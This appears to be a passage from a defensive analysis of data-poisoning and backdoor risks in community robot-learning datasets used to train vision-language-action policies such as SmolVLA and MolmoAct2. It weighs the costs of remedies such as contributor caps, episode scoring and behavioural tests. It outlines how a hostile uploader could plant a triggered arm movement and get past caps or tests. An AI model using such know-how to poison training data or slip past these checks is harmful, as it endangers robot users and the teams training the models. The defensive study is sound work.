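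The weakness of SO arms is reassuring only if their recordings are used to train policies for SO arms alone. Even for those arms, the tasks on SmolVLA's list include soldering. *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* includes 53 datasets from two-armed systems, 27 from mobile robots and ten from humanoids, and Hugging Face offers the collection for training policies that work on many kinds of robot. About a quarter of the training examples for the general version of MolmoAct2 came from SO arms, and Ai2 used that model as the starting point for policies that prepare pipettes in a laboratory and make popcorn with a pair of YAM arms.

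It is unclear whether a bad habit learned from SO recordings would carry over to a YAM arm. Each training example for MolmoAct2 includes a short description of the robot, so the model could learn to associate the habit with one kind of arm. If the habit carried over, the user would have little time to react. MolmoAct2 executes a full second of movement at a time on YAM and SO arms, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't respond to events during that second.

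Publishing a poisoned model gives an attacker more control than uploading a poisoned dataset, but it only reaches people who download models from strangers. A dataset that gets into a training pool is used to train a model that Ai2 or Hugging Face releases under its own name.

An absence of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. The descriptions of SmolVLA, v3, MolmoAct2 and the π0.5 index don't mention anyone finding a deliberately poisoned upload, or looking for one. Policies for these arms also fail so often that users have little reason to suspect sabotage when one does.

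On balance, the danger from one hostile account today is small for a model like SmolVLA and somewhat larger for MolmoAct2's SO-arm version. The most likely harm for both is a policy that works slightly worse at some tasks. The danger could increase quickly because the dataset pools are growing, newer models learn more from them, and people are starting to run those models without further training.

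### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Rough cost | What it would limit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed revisions | One commit identifier per dataset | Changes after inspection | Anything bad at the time of inspection |
| Contributor cap | 22% of the episodes in the π0.5 project | One account's influence | One person with several accounts |
| Scoring every episode | About ten times as many scores as MolmoAct2's gate | Failures scattered through a good dataset | Unwanted behaviour in an episode that still matches its label |
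| Vetted core | About six working days of viewing for 50 hours of data | Leftover effects from a less trusted pool | Poison that looks normal |
| Behavioural tests | 75 arm trials for a set like Ai2's | General faults and any trigger the testers try | Triggers they don't think of |
| Watching everything | About 31 working days for v3 | Obvious sabotage and wrong labels | Poison that looks normal |

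Every team should record revisions. For MolmoAct2, this would have meant adding 1,222 short strings to a list that Ai2 had already written.

Capping the number of episodes from each contributor takes a few lines of code, and its main drawback is the data it discards. Whether a cap would stop a determined attacker again depends on whether the attack needs a certain share of the episodes or a certain number. With a cap of 200 episodes per contributor in MolmoAct2's pool, an attacker who needed 10% of the episodes would have to use about 19 accounts, which a curator might notice, while one who needed 250 episodes would have to use only two.

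Capping frames would also be better than capping episodes, because training draws its examples from frames. In the π0.5 index, 200 episodes of average length make up 2.0% of the frames, but 200 episodes at the project's 60-second maximum would make up 6.6%.

Scoring every episode with a method like TOPReward would fix the main weakness of MolmoAct2's gate and let a team drop three bad episodes while keeping the other 47. Ai2 already had a VLM read frames from all 38,059 episodes to write the labels, so a second pass for scoring is probably affordable. The main drawback is that the scoring would introduce new mistakes. If the VLM wrongly rejected 5% of good episodes, it would remove about 1,900 of them from this pool, probably including many with unusual tasks or camera angles, which are the reason for using community data.

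A vetted core is a smaller set of recordings that people have watched, from contributors the team has some reason to trust. It is best used at the end of training, after the model has learned from the wider pool, because clean fine-tuning weakened the simpler backdoors in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' experiments. Ai2 already has the start of such a core in the human-audited datasets it used to set the pass mark for its gate. The disadvantage is that the model would finish training on a narrower range of homes and objects.

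Behavioural tests need a robot and someone to reset the table between trials. If an unwanted behaviour never appears in 75 trials, the number Ai2 ran on its SO-100, a tester can be about 95% confident that it happens less than 4% of the time under those conditions. The trials would not reveal a behaviour triggered by a duck if none of them included one.

Adding random clutter is not much better, because an occasional triggered failure would be lost among the ordinary ones. When Fang and colleagues put unfamiliar objects on the table in front of YAM arms, the MolmoAct2 variant they tested succeeded 54% of the time. It would be more promising to search the training data for objects that appear in only one account's recordings and put those on the table. Testers would also need to watch how the arm fails, since a backdoor should produce the same odd movement each time.

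Watching all of v3 once, with one camera view per episode, would take 251.5 hours, or about 31 eight-hour days. MolmoAct2's community recordings would take 23 such days. Training the SO-arm version of MolmoAct2 took about 9,200 GPU-hours, so even if an hour of a viewer's time cost ten times as much as a GPU-hour, watching all of those recordings would add only about a fifth to the training cost. The viewer would also catch many wrong labels and failed grasps that the automatic filters let through, which might justify the cost even if nobody tried to poison the data.

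A viewer would be much less reliable against a careful attacker. After weeks of watching arms pick up cubes, someone may not notice that in three episodes there is a duck in the corner and the arm waves. Software could help by comparing each episode's joint movements with those of other episodes that have the same label, and showing the viewer the most unusual ones first. The waves would stand out in the joint data even though the duck might not be noticed. Many honest recordings would also stand out, so the viewer would still have to decide which episodes were malicious.
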